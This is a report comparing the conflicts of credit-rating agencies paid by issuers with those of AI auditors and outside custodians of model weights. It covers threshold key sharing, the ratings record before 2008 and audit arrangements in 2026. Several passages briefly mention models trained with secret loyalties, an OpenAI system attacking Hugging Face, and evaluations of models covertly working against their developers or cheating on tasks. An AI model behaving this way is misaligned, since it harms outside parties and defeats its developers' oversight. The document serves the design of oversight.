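# Issuer-pays conflicts when AI companies fund their own auditors and outside custodians

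## What outside auditors and custodians of AI models do, and how they come to depend on the company

In an issuer-pays arrangement, the party being judged pays the party that judges it. The term comes from the bond market, where companies and governments that issue debt pay credit-rating agencies to grade it. AI companies similarly pay outside organisations to test their models and examine their safety and security claims. These organisations are AI auditors, though companies more often call them "evaluators" or "assessors". Some researchers would go further and have outside custodians hold part of the cryptographic key that unlocks a model. An auditor or custodian may depend on the company it oversees for its appointment, income and future work.

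### Model weights and the people who might take them

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called its weights. Anyone with a copy and enough computing hardware can run the model or change its behaviour by training it further. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, distinguishes closed models, which the public can reach only through a chat product or a programming interface, from open-weight models, which anyone can download. The developer of a closed model can turn users away, log requests or withdraw the model, but it loses that control over any copy that others obtain. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites Meta, whose open-weight models were allegedly used for military purposes that the licence forbade, and concludes that legal terms give little practical security once weights are public.

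Much of the work on protecting model weights is aimed at stopping outside thieves. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for a level of security that could plausibly defeat the most capable state hackers. An Illinois law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 will require large developers to guard their weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access (Nee, *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*). When Anthropic tightened its protections in May 2025, it described more than 100 controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. One requires two people to authorise access to the weights, and another limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold them, which slows a thief because the files are so large.

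Among insiders, the senior ones are the hardest to guard against. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) treats them as the most significant threat to a developer's internal security. A chief executive might have, or demand, permission to use a version of the model without its guardrails, the training and monitoring that stop it from helping with harmful requests. Or the executive might have the next model trained with a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve everyone while working for one person. This danger depends on AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, but security has to work against the people at the top to prevent lesser abuses too. Ordinary insiders are also a risk, because models in use inside a company add to the damage a malicious employee can do and are themselves worth stealing, as *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) points out.

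Anthropic's two-person rule protects well against a lone thief or a rogue engineer, but much less well against a chief executive who can dismiss both people. Custody by outsiders is an attempt to protect against the chief executive too.

### Five key shares, three to unlock

In threshold custody, the company encrypts the weights and splits the key into pieces, called key shares. According to *On Secure Workflow Decentralisation on the Internet* (2010), a secret split this way is easy to compute from any *k* of its *n* pieces but cannot be recovered from fewer than *k*.

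Suppose a company makes five shares and sets the quorum, the number needed to unlock the weights, at three. It keeps two and gives one each to a university, a retired judge and a security firm. To load the model onto new machines, the executives enter their two shares and ask the outsiders for a third. If all three outsiders decline, the weights stay unreadable. A thief who steals two shares can't unlock the weights, and losing one share in a fire does no harm because four remain.

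The mathematics is simple enough to sketch. Choose a quadratic curve at random, except that its height at zero is the key. Each share is one other point on the curve. Three points fix a quadratic exactly, so three holders can draw the curve and read off the key. Two points fit a different quadratic for every possible key, and so reveal nothing about which key is right. (Real systems do this in modular arithmetic, which works with whole numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock.)

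Control then depends on who holds the shares. The 2010 paper describes a company in which the president alone, two vice-presidents or three executives can sign a document. With a quorum of three, the company could do this by giving the president three shares, each vice-president two and each executive one. Under the same quorum, an AI company that kept three of its five shares could act without its custodians.

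The cryptography is already used in high-security key management and in commercial products that protect cryptocurrency wallets, according to *Thetacrypt* (2025). But a quorum controls only whether the weights are unlocked. Once they are readable in a computer's memory, whoever runs that computer can copy them, unless the hardware prevents it.

### An opinion and a consent

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of a leading AI developer as rigorous third-party verification of its safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. The audit produces an opinion, so even if an auditor concludes that a model gives dangerous help with pathogens, the company can still release it unless a law or contract says otherwise. The finding constrains the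 company only if a board, customer, insurer or regulator acts on it.

A custodian's decision to give or withhold consent takes effect at once. If enough custodians withhold their shares, the weights stay locked, whether or not anyone else agrees.

Auditors and custodians therefore give way to pressure differently. An auditor can yield by degrees, by narrowing the scope, softening the wording or leaving out a test that went badly. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely shows whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings, so readers may never find out. A custodian has to answer yes or no on a particular day, and the company knows immediately who refused. Their mistakes also have different consequences. An auditor can partly correct a bad report in the next one, but a custodian who wrongly consents may not be able to undo it if someone copies the weights in the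 meantime. A custodian who wrongly refuses may stop a company's business.

Custodians also need to know what they are consenting to. A retired judge who holds a key share cannot tell from the request alone whether the executives want to serve customers or remove the guardrails. The judge will have to rely on what the company or an auditor says, so a weak audit can also weaken custody.

### Who chooses, who pays and who retains

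The company can influence an overseer in three ways. It can choose the overseer, pay it, and decide whether to renew, end or replace the engagement (retention power). The term "issuer-pays" emphasizes only the payment.

Most proposals for reform start with who pays the auditors. According to Brundage and colleagues, AI assessment organisations generally get their money from a mix of philanthropy and AI companies. Other possible payers they list are insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes sectors, or an industry-wide levy. They warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate can end up rubber-stamping. They don't recommend any one funding model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

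Suppose a levy on all AI developers pays a fixed $2 million for each annual audit, so no developer pays an auditor directly. Each developer still picks its auditor from four approved firms and decides every year whether to return. If one firm reports serious weaknesses in how a developer guards its weights, the developer can pick a more lenient firm the next year. The critical firm then loses $2 million a year, as it would if the developer had been paying it directly, and the other three firms see this happen. The levy would not prevent opinion shopping either, in which the developer asks all four firms in advance for their views on a disputed test and hires the one with the most convenient view. Removing these pressures would require assigned selection, in which a third party picks the auditor, and some limit on the developer's power to drop that auditor.

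A developer's power to keep or drop an assessor has some force even when it pays no fee. Developers take part in outside evaluations voluntarily and keep considerable contractual leverage over the terms. An assessor that wants to see the next model has to stay on good terms with the developer, which Brundage and colleagues say creates implicit pressure to avoid findings that might lead to a loss of access. Even an evaluator funded by charity can feel that pressure. Miles Brundage, the paper's lead author, spent seven years at OpenAI. He told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, that nobody forces the companies to work with outside experts and that they "kind of write their own rules."

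The company has the same three levers over a custodian, and its power to keep or replace custodians can take a technical form. Unless the system prevents it, a company that once assembles a quorum for a legitimate purpose could re-encrypt the weights under a new key and give shares of that key to more compliant people. Paying the old custodians for life from an endowment would not stop this.

### Five threats to independence

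The international code of ethics for accountants names five threats to an auditor's independence, and all five also apply to AI.

| Threat | Source of the bias | Example with an AI auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | The auditor's own income or prospects | An evaluator that earns half its revenue from one developer tones down a finding shortly before renewal. |
| Self-review | The auditor's own earlier work or decisions | A firm helps to design a developer's safeguards against misuse and then certifies them. |
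| Advocacy | A side the auditor has already taken | An evaluator argues a developer's case to legislators and later reports on whether the same developer keeps its promises. |
| Familiarity | Long or close relations | After six years with the same safety team, a lead evaluator accepts results she would once have rerun. |
| Intimidation | Threats or pressure, open or implied | A developer hints that an evaluator who publishes a critical result will not see the next model. |

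Fee dependence is the share of an overseer's income that comes from the party it oversees. It bears most directly on self-interest and makes intimidation easier, but has little to do with familiarity. Overseers can also have financial interests other than fees. Kahn reports that people with the mix of skills AI auditing requires often get lucrative offers from the companies they would audit, so even an evaluator employed by a charity may be influenced by the prospect of a job at one of them. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and audit roles in either direction.

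Accountants also distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. Independence in fact is a state of mind in which the auditor bases its conclusions on the evidence and doesn't let other interests influence them. Independence in appearance depends on what a reasonable, informed outsider would conclude from the auditor's visible ties. An evaluator that gets 60% of its income from one developer might always report its findings accurately, but sensible people would still doubt it. Even an evaluator with no financial ties might be biased because it hopes the developer will offer it a job. Because nobody can inspect an auditor's state of mind, independence rules mostly address visible ties.

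Funding can quickly raise questions about the appearance of bias, as it does for AVERI, the non-profit that Brundage founded to promote AI auditing. Its funders include an insurer that specialises in AI, and Kahn reports that it has also taken donations from current and former non-executive employees of leading AI companies. This funding is not evidence of bias, but a sceptical reader would want to know about it, so disclosure is the right response.

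### Outside custody of weights so far

Limited searches of research papers, company pages and news in late 2026 found no AI developer that has given outsiders shares of a key to its model weights. A private arrangement could exist, since contracts between developers and outside assessors are rarely public. But a company that had given up sole control of its weights would have good reason to advertise it.

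The proposal closest to company-level custody is *Moving Beyond the Open vs. Closed AI Debate*, which OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, submitted to a US government consultation during the Biden administration. A company would load its model into a secure enclave, a chip that uses a sealed private key to prove to outsiders which software it is running. The company would share control with a national regulator and an ethics committee, and the enclave would permit a given use only if two of the three approved. The company would therefore need the approval of only one outsider, and the two outsiders could together approve a use that the company opposed. OpenMined acknowledged that no complete system of this kind existed yet and thought one could be ready in two to three years.

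Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would make governments the custodians. Nine founding countries would jointly sponsor the development of AI able to do essentially all economically useful work. Each would hold part of what is needed to decrypt the model's weights, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could unlock the model. This is meant to stop the United States, which would host half the computing power, from taking over the project. Forethought presents the plan as a work in progress and would use the encryption only if it is technically feasible. Because no company would appoint or pay these custodians, most of the issuer-pays problem would disappear, though states could still put other kinds of pressure on one another.

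Two other ideas sound similar but concern hardware. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has suggested that industrial AI chips should keep running only if they receive up to three signatures a week from international bodies, Windows Central reports. That would give outsiders some control over computing power in general, but not over one company's weights in particular. The firm OPAQUE has published a "Weight Custody Manifest", which *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes as a standard that ties weights to approved machines. It does not give key shares to outsiders, and its public demonstration used synthetic evidence in place of real chips.

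In practice, the closest thing to outside consent is a joint test inside an enclave. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial between Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute in which both sides reviewed and signed the code before it could run. The stakes were low because the trial used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's own, and only five rows of test data. The procedure took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The transfer and computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent nearly all the rest preparing and approving the computation.

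Google DeepMind applied the method to a commercial model in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that outside evaluators tested a Gemini model without seeing its weights, while Google could not see their test questions. The software again required approval for each party's code and data, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The outsiders had a real say over this one evaluation, but Google could still run, alter or release Gemini everywhere else without asking them.

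Researchers can examine actual engagements by AI auditors, but no comparable record exists for paid custodians of model weights. Any prediction of how these custodians would behave has to rely on analogies to other people who have been paid to hold a veto, such as trustees.

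## How payment by issuers inflated credit ratings before 2008

Paid examiners have a long record, unlike paid custodians, and credit ratings are among the best-studied examples. A credit rating is a letter grade for the risk that a borrower will fail to repay a bond. The scale runs from AAA, the safest, through AA, A and BBB, down to grades that investors call junk. Three American agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, dominate the business. Investors paid for ratings for about sixty years before issuers began to pay. About thirty-five years later, the agencies downgraded thousands of AAA mortgage securities within months. Economists still disagree about how much of this failure was due to issuers paying for ratings.

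### From manuals for investors to fees from issuers

John Moody published the first public bond ratings in 1909, mostly of railway bonds, and his firm and its early rivals sold their ratings to investors in manuals. From the 1930s, American regulators began using ratings to decide which bonds were safe enough for banks to hold. The economist Lawrence White (2010) describes this as regulators outsourcing their judgments, and argues that it made the agencies central to the bond market. Investors now needed the ratings whether or not they found them informative.

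Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. They switched partly because investors could free-ride on ratings that others had paid for, which reduced sales, while issuers needed ratings to reach many buyers. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, created an official category of recognised agencies. Seven firms initially belonged to it, and mergers reduced them to three (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, *The Credit Ratings Game*, 2010).

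Moody's and S&P began charging issuers four years apart, which makes it possible to test whether who pays affects ratings. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. Once S&P charged them too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. A change in the economy can't easily explain this, because it would have affected Moody's ratings as well.

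The effect was small. S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, which lowered the interest rate on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year at 1974 prices. But ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees, or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) studies the same two switches and offers a more favorable explanation. A company may share more confidential information with an agency it pays, so that agency's more optimistic rating may be better informed. The data partly support this. Companies later earned higher profits where an issuer-paid agency had been more optimistic, and issuer-paid agencies became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults than investor-paid ones.

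Both findings can be right. Better information would explain why ratings became more accurate. It explains less well why S&P raised its ratings only where fees or stakes were high, although large borrowers may also have had the most to disclose. Issuer payment seems to have brought both better information and a slight upward bias to ratings of ordinary corporate bonds in the 1970s, and investors may not have been worse off.

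### How an arranger got a AAA rating

Mortgage securities were much harder for the agencies to rate. An investment bank, called the arranger, pools thousands of home loans and sells bonds that pay out as the homeowners repay. It divides the bonds into layers called tranches. Losses fall on the bottom tranche first, so the top one can be far safer than the average loan. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) does the same with a pool of other debts, which before 2008 often included the lower tranches of mortgage securities. Investors accept the lowest interest on AAA bonds, so the arranger wants the AAA tranche to be as large as possible.

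Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, describe how a CDO got its rating:

1. The arranger ran the agency's own software, which was free, and so usually knew the likely result before asking for a rating.
2. It sent an outline of the deal to a business manager at one or more agencies. The business manager passed it to an analytical manager, and their two groups decided whether to take the job.
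3. An analyst estimated how much the pool might lose. The arranger had often not finished buying the assets, so the analyst worked from a projection of what the pool would contain. The agency and the arranger could go back and forth over the assumptions.
4. If they couldn't agree, the arranger could pay a small fee to break the contract and try another agency.
5. The agency released preliminary ratings, the arranger sold the bonds, and a different analyst monitored them afterwards.

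The arranger had a large stake in the ratings because the sale documents typically made the sale conditional on each tranche receiving a minimum rating. If a rating fell short, the arranger had to redesign the deal or find a more lenient agency.

The negotiation in step 3 could change the result a great deal. Suppose an agency gives AAA only to a tranche with no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of loss. In its simulations, losses exceed 30% of the pool in one run out of 1,000. The lower tranches must then absorb the first 30% of losses, which leaves 70% of the pool for the AAA tranche. If the arranger persuades the analyst that the loans are less likely to default together, very large losses become rarer in the simulations. The 1-in-1,000 loss might fall to 20%, and the AAA tranche would then grow to 80% without any change to the loans. Nobody could observe in advance how likely the loans were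 to default together, and new kinds of mortgage had little history from which to estimate it.

Agencies were under further pressure because they typically earned their fee only if they issued the rating, according to a 2008 SEC examination cited by Bolton and colleagues. In the SEC's sample of deals involving subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit), 12 arrangers accounted for 80%. An analyst who refused to give way on one assumption could therefore put many later deals at risk.

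A July 2004 memorandum from S&P gave "Client Value Managers", who were responsible for the commercial relationship with clients, a role in discussing the criteria for ratings. Efing and Hau (2015) quote the memorandum in *Structured debt ratings*, and the US Justice Department later used it in its lawsuit against S&P.

### Three honest raters and one published rating

Opinion shopping can inflate ratings even if every rater is honest. Suppose three agencies each score the safety of a bond whose true score is 50. Each agency is right on average, but their errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of one point. They score the bond 49.2, 50.3 and 51.1. The issuer pays for the 51.1 and publishes it, and investors never see the other two scores.

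The highest of three such scores exceeds the truth by an average of 3/(2√π), or about 0.85 standard deviations. The bias is 0.56 with two agencies and 1.16 with five. Investors generally could not correct for this bias because they did not know how many agencies had looked at a deal. If they had known that the issuer had chosen the best of three, they could have subtracted 0.85 and been right on average. Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's, acknowledged in 2008 that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on" and that the market couldn't tell which agencies had seen a deal but not been hired to rate it.

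Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, and until the years before the crisis upgrades were more common than downgrades. The economists Skreta and Veldkamp explain the late trouble by the growing complexity of securities. When an issuer shops for ratings and uses the best one, the bias grows in proportion to the raters' errors, so the issuer gains most when honest raters disagree most. If those errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 points on a plain corporate bond, choosing the best of three ratings adds an average of only 0.085 points. On a complicated security with a standard deviation of one point, it adds 0.85.

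The figure of 0.85 depends on the agencies' errors being independent, but agencies that use similar data and methods will share some errors. If half the variance in their errors is common to all three, the bias from shopping falls to about 0.60 standard deviations. However, a second opinion offers no protection against the errors they share. If all three agencies underestimate the chance of a national fall in house prices, their ratings will be wrong even though they agree.

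The evidence that ratings shopping drove the failures is mixed. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) studied CDOs backed by mortgage securities and similar debts. Tranches rated by only one agency, particularly S&P, were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, which is consistent with the other agencies having been less generous. Yet AAA tranches of CDOs rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. If the agencies had rated honestly and issuers had simply chosen the most favorable ratings, tranches with a second AAA should have been safer, so the agencies' own standards probably weakened as well.

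### When a client is worth more than a reputation

The agencies' usual defence was that inflating ratings would hurt their own business, because investors would stop trusting them. For an agency that cares only about money, that holds if the expected loss from being found out is larger than the fees it keeps by inflating. Suppose a client worth 10 will leave unless it gets a AAA rating it doesn't deserve, and the agency would lose another 90 in future fees if investors found out. If the chance of exposure is 5%, inflating the rating has an expected cost of 4.5 and keeps 10, so the agency inflates. If the chance is 20%, the expected cost is 18 and the agency stays honest. The break-even chance is about 11%.

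Bolton and colleagues build this comparison into a model of the market. An agency posts a fee, privately receives an imperfect signal about whether an investment is good or bad, and proposes a rating, which the issuer can buy or decline. No issuer buys a bad rating, so the agency gets its fee only for a good one, and it inflates the rating whenever the fee exceeds what it expects to lose from damage to its reputation. Investors can catch it only if the investment defaults. Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can then tell a lie from an honest mistake, a simplification they call "somewhat extreme". In practice, an agency can usually blame its rating model, so it is less likely to be exposed.

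In the model, sophisticated investors understand the conflict and discount the rating, while trusting investors take it at face value. A trusting investor can have little reason to check, as with a pension fund manager whose pay hardly depends on returns. Raters are more likely to inflate ratings in a boom, when more investors are trusting and fewer defaults occur to expose the inflation. They are also more likely to do so for large or repeat issuers.

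A second agency provides another opinion but also gives the issuer another chance to shop for a favorable rating. Under a broad range of conditions in the model, the market is less efficient with two agencies than with one. Paying the fee up front would remove the agency's reason to inflate ratings, but the issuer could still publish only the ratings it liked.

*Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) finds that reputation keeps an agency honest only if it earns a large enough share of its income from sources other than rating complex products. When complex products become a major source of income, the agency is too lax at least some of the time, and it always inflates ratings once its reputation is good enough. An agency might therefore spend years building trust through accurate ratings and then use that trust to sell inflated ones, because investors pay the most for a product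 falsely rated AAA when they trust the agency that rated it.

This matches the timing of the boom, in which Moody's profits tripled between 2002 and 2006 as mortgage securities and CDOs multiplied. Mathis and colleagues also found that, other things being equal, the share of subprime mortgage securities rated AAA had risen over the previous eight years. The rise fits their model, but mistaken optimism about house prices could also have caused it.

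### Looking for the bias in actual ratings

To find out whether agencies favoured their clients, researchers need an estimate of what an unbiased rating would have been. Griffin and Tang had an unusually good one, from a rating agency's own model. Using data from one of the three main agencies on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, they compared the AAA share that the model supported with the share the agency approved.

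The model itself looked ordinary, as its results had a correlation of 0.82 with those of a simple simulation that the two economists ran themselves. But the AAA share the agency approved had a correlation of only 0.49 with the share the model supported. The agency had adjusted the model's results, and 84% of the adjustments were upward. On average, the adjustments added 12.1 percentage points to the AAA share.

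| CDOs grouped by the model's result | AAA share in the model | Adjustment | AAA share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 42.6% | +26.8 points | 69.4% |
| Highest fifth | about 85% | about zero | 85.3% |

The weakest deals got the largest favorable adjustments, as one would expect if arrangers were aiming for a certain amount of AAA whatever the pool contained. Griffin and Tang checked for factors the model left out, such as the skill of the CDO's manager or the insurance on its bonds, and found that these did not explain the adjustments. Stronger evidence is that CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades, which should not have happened if the analysts had been correcting the model's mistakes.

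The agency also departed from its published standard for defaults. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only its standard for AA. Griffin and Tang's 2012 journal version concludes that, with the adjustments and the looser standard combined, AAA tranches had on average the protection appropriate to BBB. The 2009 draft put the resulting overvaluation at about $86 billion for the 916 CDOs. This is strong evidence that the ratings were too high, but it doesn't show why any particular analyst made an adjustment. S&P's president told Congress in October 2008 that the SEC had found no evidence of the agency lowering its standards to please issuers. In one email, an analyst wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it", but damaging emails were few among the more than two million the SEC had examined.

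Efing and Hau tested the motive more directly by asking whether agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business. They matched 672 deals, 620 of them European, with the agencies that had rated them, producing 1,404 pairs. To compare whole deals, they converted each tranche's letter rating into the extra interest that investors typically demanded for that rating, then averaged these figures across the deal. A lower average meant a better rating. They controlled for late payments on the underlying loans, cash reserves, insurance and other signs of risk. They also controlled for lasting differences between issuers, so that a generally careful bank would not look like a favoured one.

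An increase of one standard deviation in the business shared between an issuer and an agency was associated with a rating 41% better than the sample average on this measure. The pattern held for all three agencies and was stronger for deals with many tranches and for those issued from 2004 to 2006, as the reputation models predict. Part of the association may arise because issuers give more work to agencies that have already treated them well. Bolton and colleagues cite research by Faltin-Traeger, who found that repeat issuers were more likely to stay with an agency after a favourable early rating. In that case too, issuers' power to keep or drop an agency would have rewarded leniency, even if no analyst consciously favoured a client.

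He, Qian and Strahan found, according to Efing and Hau, that investors demanded higher interest on mortgage securities from issuers with a large market share, as they would if they suspected that big issuers got generous ratings. So some investors saw the problem and charged for it, like the sophisticated investors in the model.

Fitch's growth turned a market of two large agencies into one of three, which provides evidence on the effects of competition. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as Fitch expanded, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and their quality fell. This fits the idea that issuers have more power when they have more agencies to choose from. But Fitch did not gain business at random, and it may have grown fastest in industries where ratings were rising for other reasons. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased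 Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, reexamined the result with that difficulty in mind. The evidence from Fitch's growth supports the models less strongly than the evidence from CDOs does.

The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations had access to the agencies' records. Its 2011 report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, describes how Moody's and S&P kept issuing AAA ratings in the first half of 2007 as subprime lenders failed and borrowers defaulted. In the first week of July, S&P issued more than 1,500 new ratings of mortgage securities, nearly as many as in an average month that spring. Moody's issued about 675 between 5 and 11 July, nearly double its recent weekly average. The mass downgrades began almost immediately after. The subcommittee called the timing troubling and asked whether the agencies had rushed the ratings through. Arrangers may have been rushing just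 as much to finish their deals, but the agencies were still selling new ratings on a class of securities they were about to downgrade.

Benmelech and Dlugosz counted more than 2,000 downgrades in November 2007 alone, and 500 tranches fell by more than ten notches, the small steps that divide the letter grades. More than 11,000 of the downgrades in 2007 and 2008 were of securities first rated AAA.

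### What else went wrong

Payment by issuers can't explain all of this. The agencies also had bad models and little relevant historical data. S&P's president said in 2008 that the data and assumptions his agency used had "significantly underestimated the severity" of what followed. An independent rater with the same assumptions about house prices would have made many of the same mistakes. Loan quality had also been deteriorating, and fraud in some loans gave the raters false information.

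Downgrades may also exaggerate how wrong the original ratings were. By 2013, AAA-rated American mortgage securities issued without government backing had lost 2.3% on average, and a small share of them accounted for most of the losses. Many investors who held on got nearly all their money back. CDOs are stronger evidence of serious inflation, because slightly underestimating how likely their assets are to default together can make a tranche look safe when it could be wiped out.

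Regulation made every rating error more harmful. According to Efing and Hau, ratings played a role in at least 44 SEC rules by June 2008. A bank or fund might need a AAA bond to satisfy a rule and have little interest in whether the bond deserved that rating. Some investors gained from inflated ratings, because an overrated bond let them earn more interest while still complying. This also weakens agencies' incentive to protect their reputations, since customers who need AAA ratings to satisfy a regulator have less reason to abandon an agency that awards them too freely.

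Raters paid by investors would face the same incentive. A fund that would have to sell a bond after a downgrade has reason to press the agency not to downgrade it, while a fund about to buy the bond might prefer a lower rating and price. Investor payment also brings back free-riding. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2023) compares the two arrangements in a model and finds that investor payment is efficient if investors can overcome the free-rider problem, but that otherwise they buy too little information.

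The record of investor-paid agencies is also mixed. Efing and Hau cite a comparison by Cornaggia and Cornaggia in which Rapid Ratings, which is paid by subscribers, was quicker and more accurate than Moody's. In the 1970s, however, it was the issuer-paid agencies that became more accurate. This may be because issuer payment gave agencies access to valuable confidential information, but by the 2000s a large issuer's business was valuable enough to endanger an agency's judgment in using that information.

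The conflict of interest has continued since the crisis. In *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, Herpfer and Maturana (2025) studied companies with loans whose interest rates depend on measures such as the company's credit rating. They found that agencies are slower and less likely to downgrade a company when doing so would raise its borrowing costs, especially if it is one of their most profitable clients. The banks that make these loans charge for the risk of inflated ratings and are more likely to sell the loans that carry more of it. Later buyers don't charge as much for that risk. Settlements between the agencies and the US government have not stopped the inflation.

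Fees for other services give issuers another way to influence ratings. Moody's earned $2.3 billion from ratings in 2015 and $1.2 billion from other services, according to Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*. The article discusses work by Baghai and Becker, who studied issuers that bought other services from their rating agency, using disclosures that Indian regulators began to require in 2010. They concluded that this revenue remains a source of conflict. A rule that limited only rating fees would not address this conflict.

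### From bond ratings to AI audits

An AI audit in 2026 has more in common with rating a mortgage security in 2005 than with rating a corporate bond in 1975. The subject is new and complicated, experts disagree about how to test it, and the party being examined holds most of the information. When honest auditors disagree widely, a developer has more to gain from shopping for a favorable opinion. An audit report is harder to shop for than a letter grade, because the developer has to suppress or reword particular findings rather than pick the highest of three scores. But if the report ends in a single conclusion that the risks are acceptable, the developer can shop for that conclusion the way an issuer could shop for the highest rating.

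AI auditors also have fewer potential clients than the rating agencies had, so losing one would hurt them more. In the example above, the agency risked 90 to keep a client worth 10, and an 11% chance of exposure was enough to keep it honest. An auditor with four equal clients would risk 75 to keep a client worth 25, so the chance of exposure would have to be 33%. An auditor with a single client would have no other fees to protect. Fee dependence is therefore a greater danger in AI than it was in bonds, unless the auditor has substantial outside income or cares about accuracy for its own sake, as many people who enter AI safety presumably do.

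A careless AI auditor is probably also less likely to be exposed than a careless credit rater. Raters assess thousands of bonds, and outsiders can check the ratings against the defaults. Suppose a rater gives each of 916 securities a 1% chance of defaulting within a year when the true figure is 5%. The rater expects about 9 defaults and sees about 46, and investors will soon question the ratings, even though defaults tend to cluster. Now suppose an auditor puts the chance of a catastrophe involving one developer's models at 1% a year when it is really 5%. Five years without a catastrophe would be 95% likely if the annual risk were 1% and 77% likely if it were 5%, so the public would learn almost nothing about the auditor's judgment from those years.

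Some mistakes would come to light much sooner. If an auditor endorses the safeguards on a public chatbot, thousands of users can try to bypass them the same day. Claims about how a developer protects its weights, or how it uses an unreleased model internally, are much harder for outsiders to check. The reputation models therefore predict that auditors will be more lenient on internal matters than on public ones. An auditor's accurate work on public models would be poor evidence of how it handles internal matters.

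AI audits also have fewer readers than credit ratings did. Bond investors needed a rating before they could buy, whereas few people yet make decisions that depend on an AI auditor's opinion. This weakens the auditor's position, because a developer that dislikes its findings can often do without an audit, while few CDO arrangers could do without a rating. It also reduces the motive to inflate, since a flattering opinion is worth little to the developer if nobody relies on it. If laws, insurers or large customers began to insist on a favourable audit, more people would have reason to check the auditor's work, but developers would also have reason to shop for a lenient auditor, just as arrangers had reason to shop for a AAA rating.

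## How AI companies choose, pay and constrain their auditors now

On 29 September 2026, leaders of six American technology companies promised to bring in independent auditors for their most advanced AI models. They signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document, for Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks for:

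1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as its developers intend, during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all of this and receives reports from both the internal and the external auditors.

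The accord does not define "independent". A company could meet the third requirement with a firm that earns nearly all its income from that company, or with one that a large investor in the company controls. The fourth layer helps a little, because the findings of an auditor that reports to directors reach people other than the managers whose work it criticises. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and President Trump, who also signed it, told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves.

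The European Union has started to define what makes an external evaluator qualified and independent. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop on these requirements.

### From "employee-like access" to a pilot

Some of the companies had already promised more than the accord asks. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators among its staff, with employee-level access, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge on 12 September. Altman's pledge followed news that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

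The case for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies is strong. Until recently, they often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which specialises in testing whether models deceive their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such late tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm inside the company long before release. That risk depends on procedures, such as whether the company monitors every internal use, that testing the model alone would not reveal.

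On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organisations: Apollo; METR, best known for measuring the length of tasks AI systems can complete; Transluce, a non-profit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it works with |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, records of flagged behaviour, some researchers |
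| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected internal tests and many past transcripts |
| Goodfire | Problems in training runs that show up in a model's internals | Its own analysis platform, used by researchers it sends to OpenAI |

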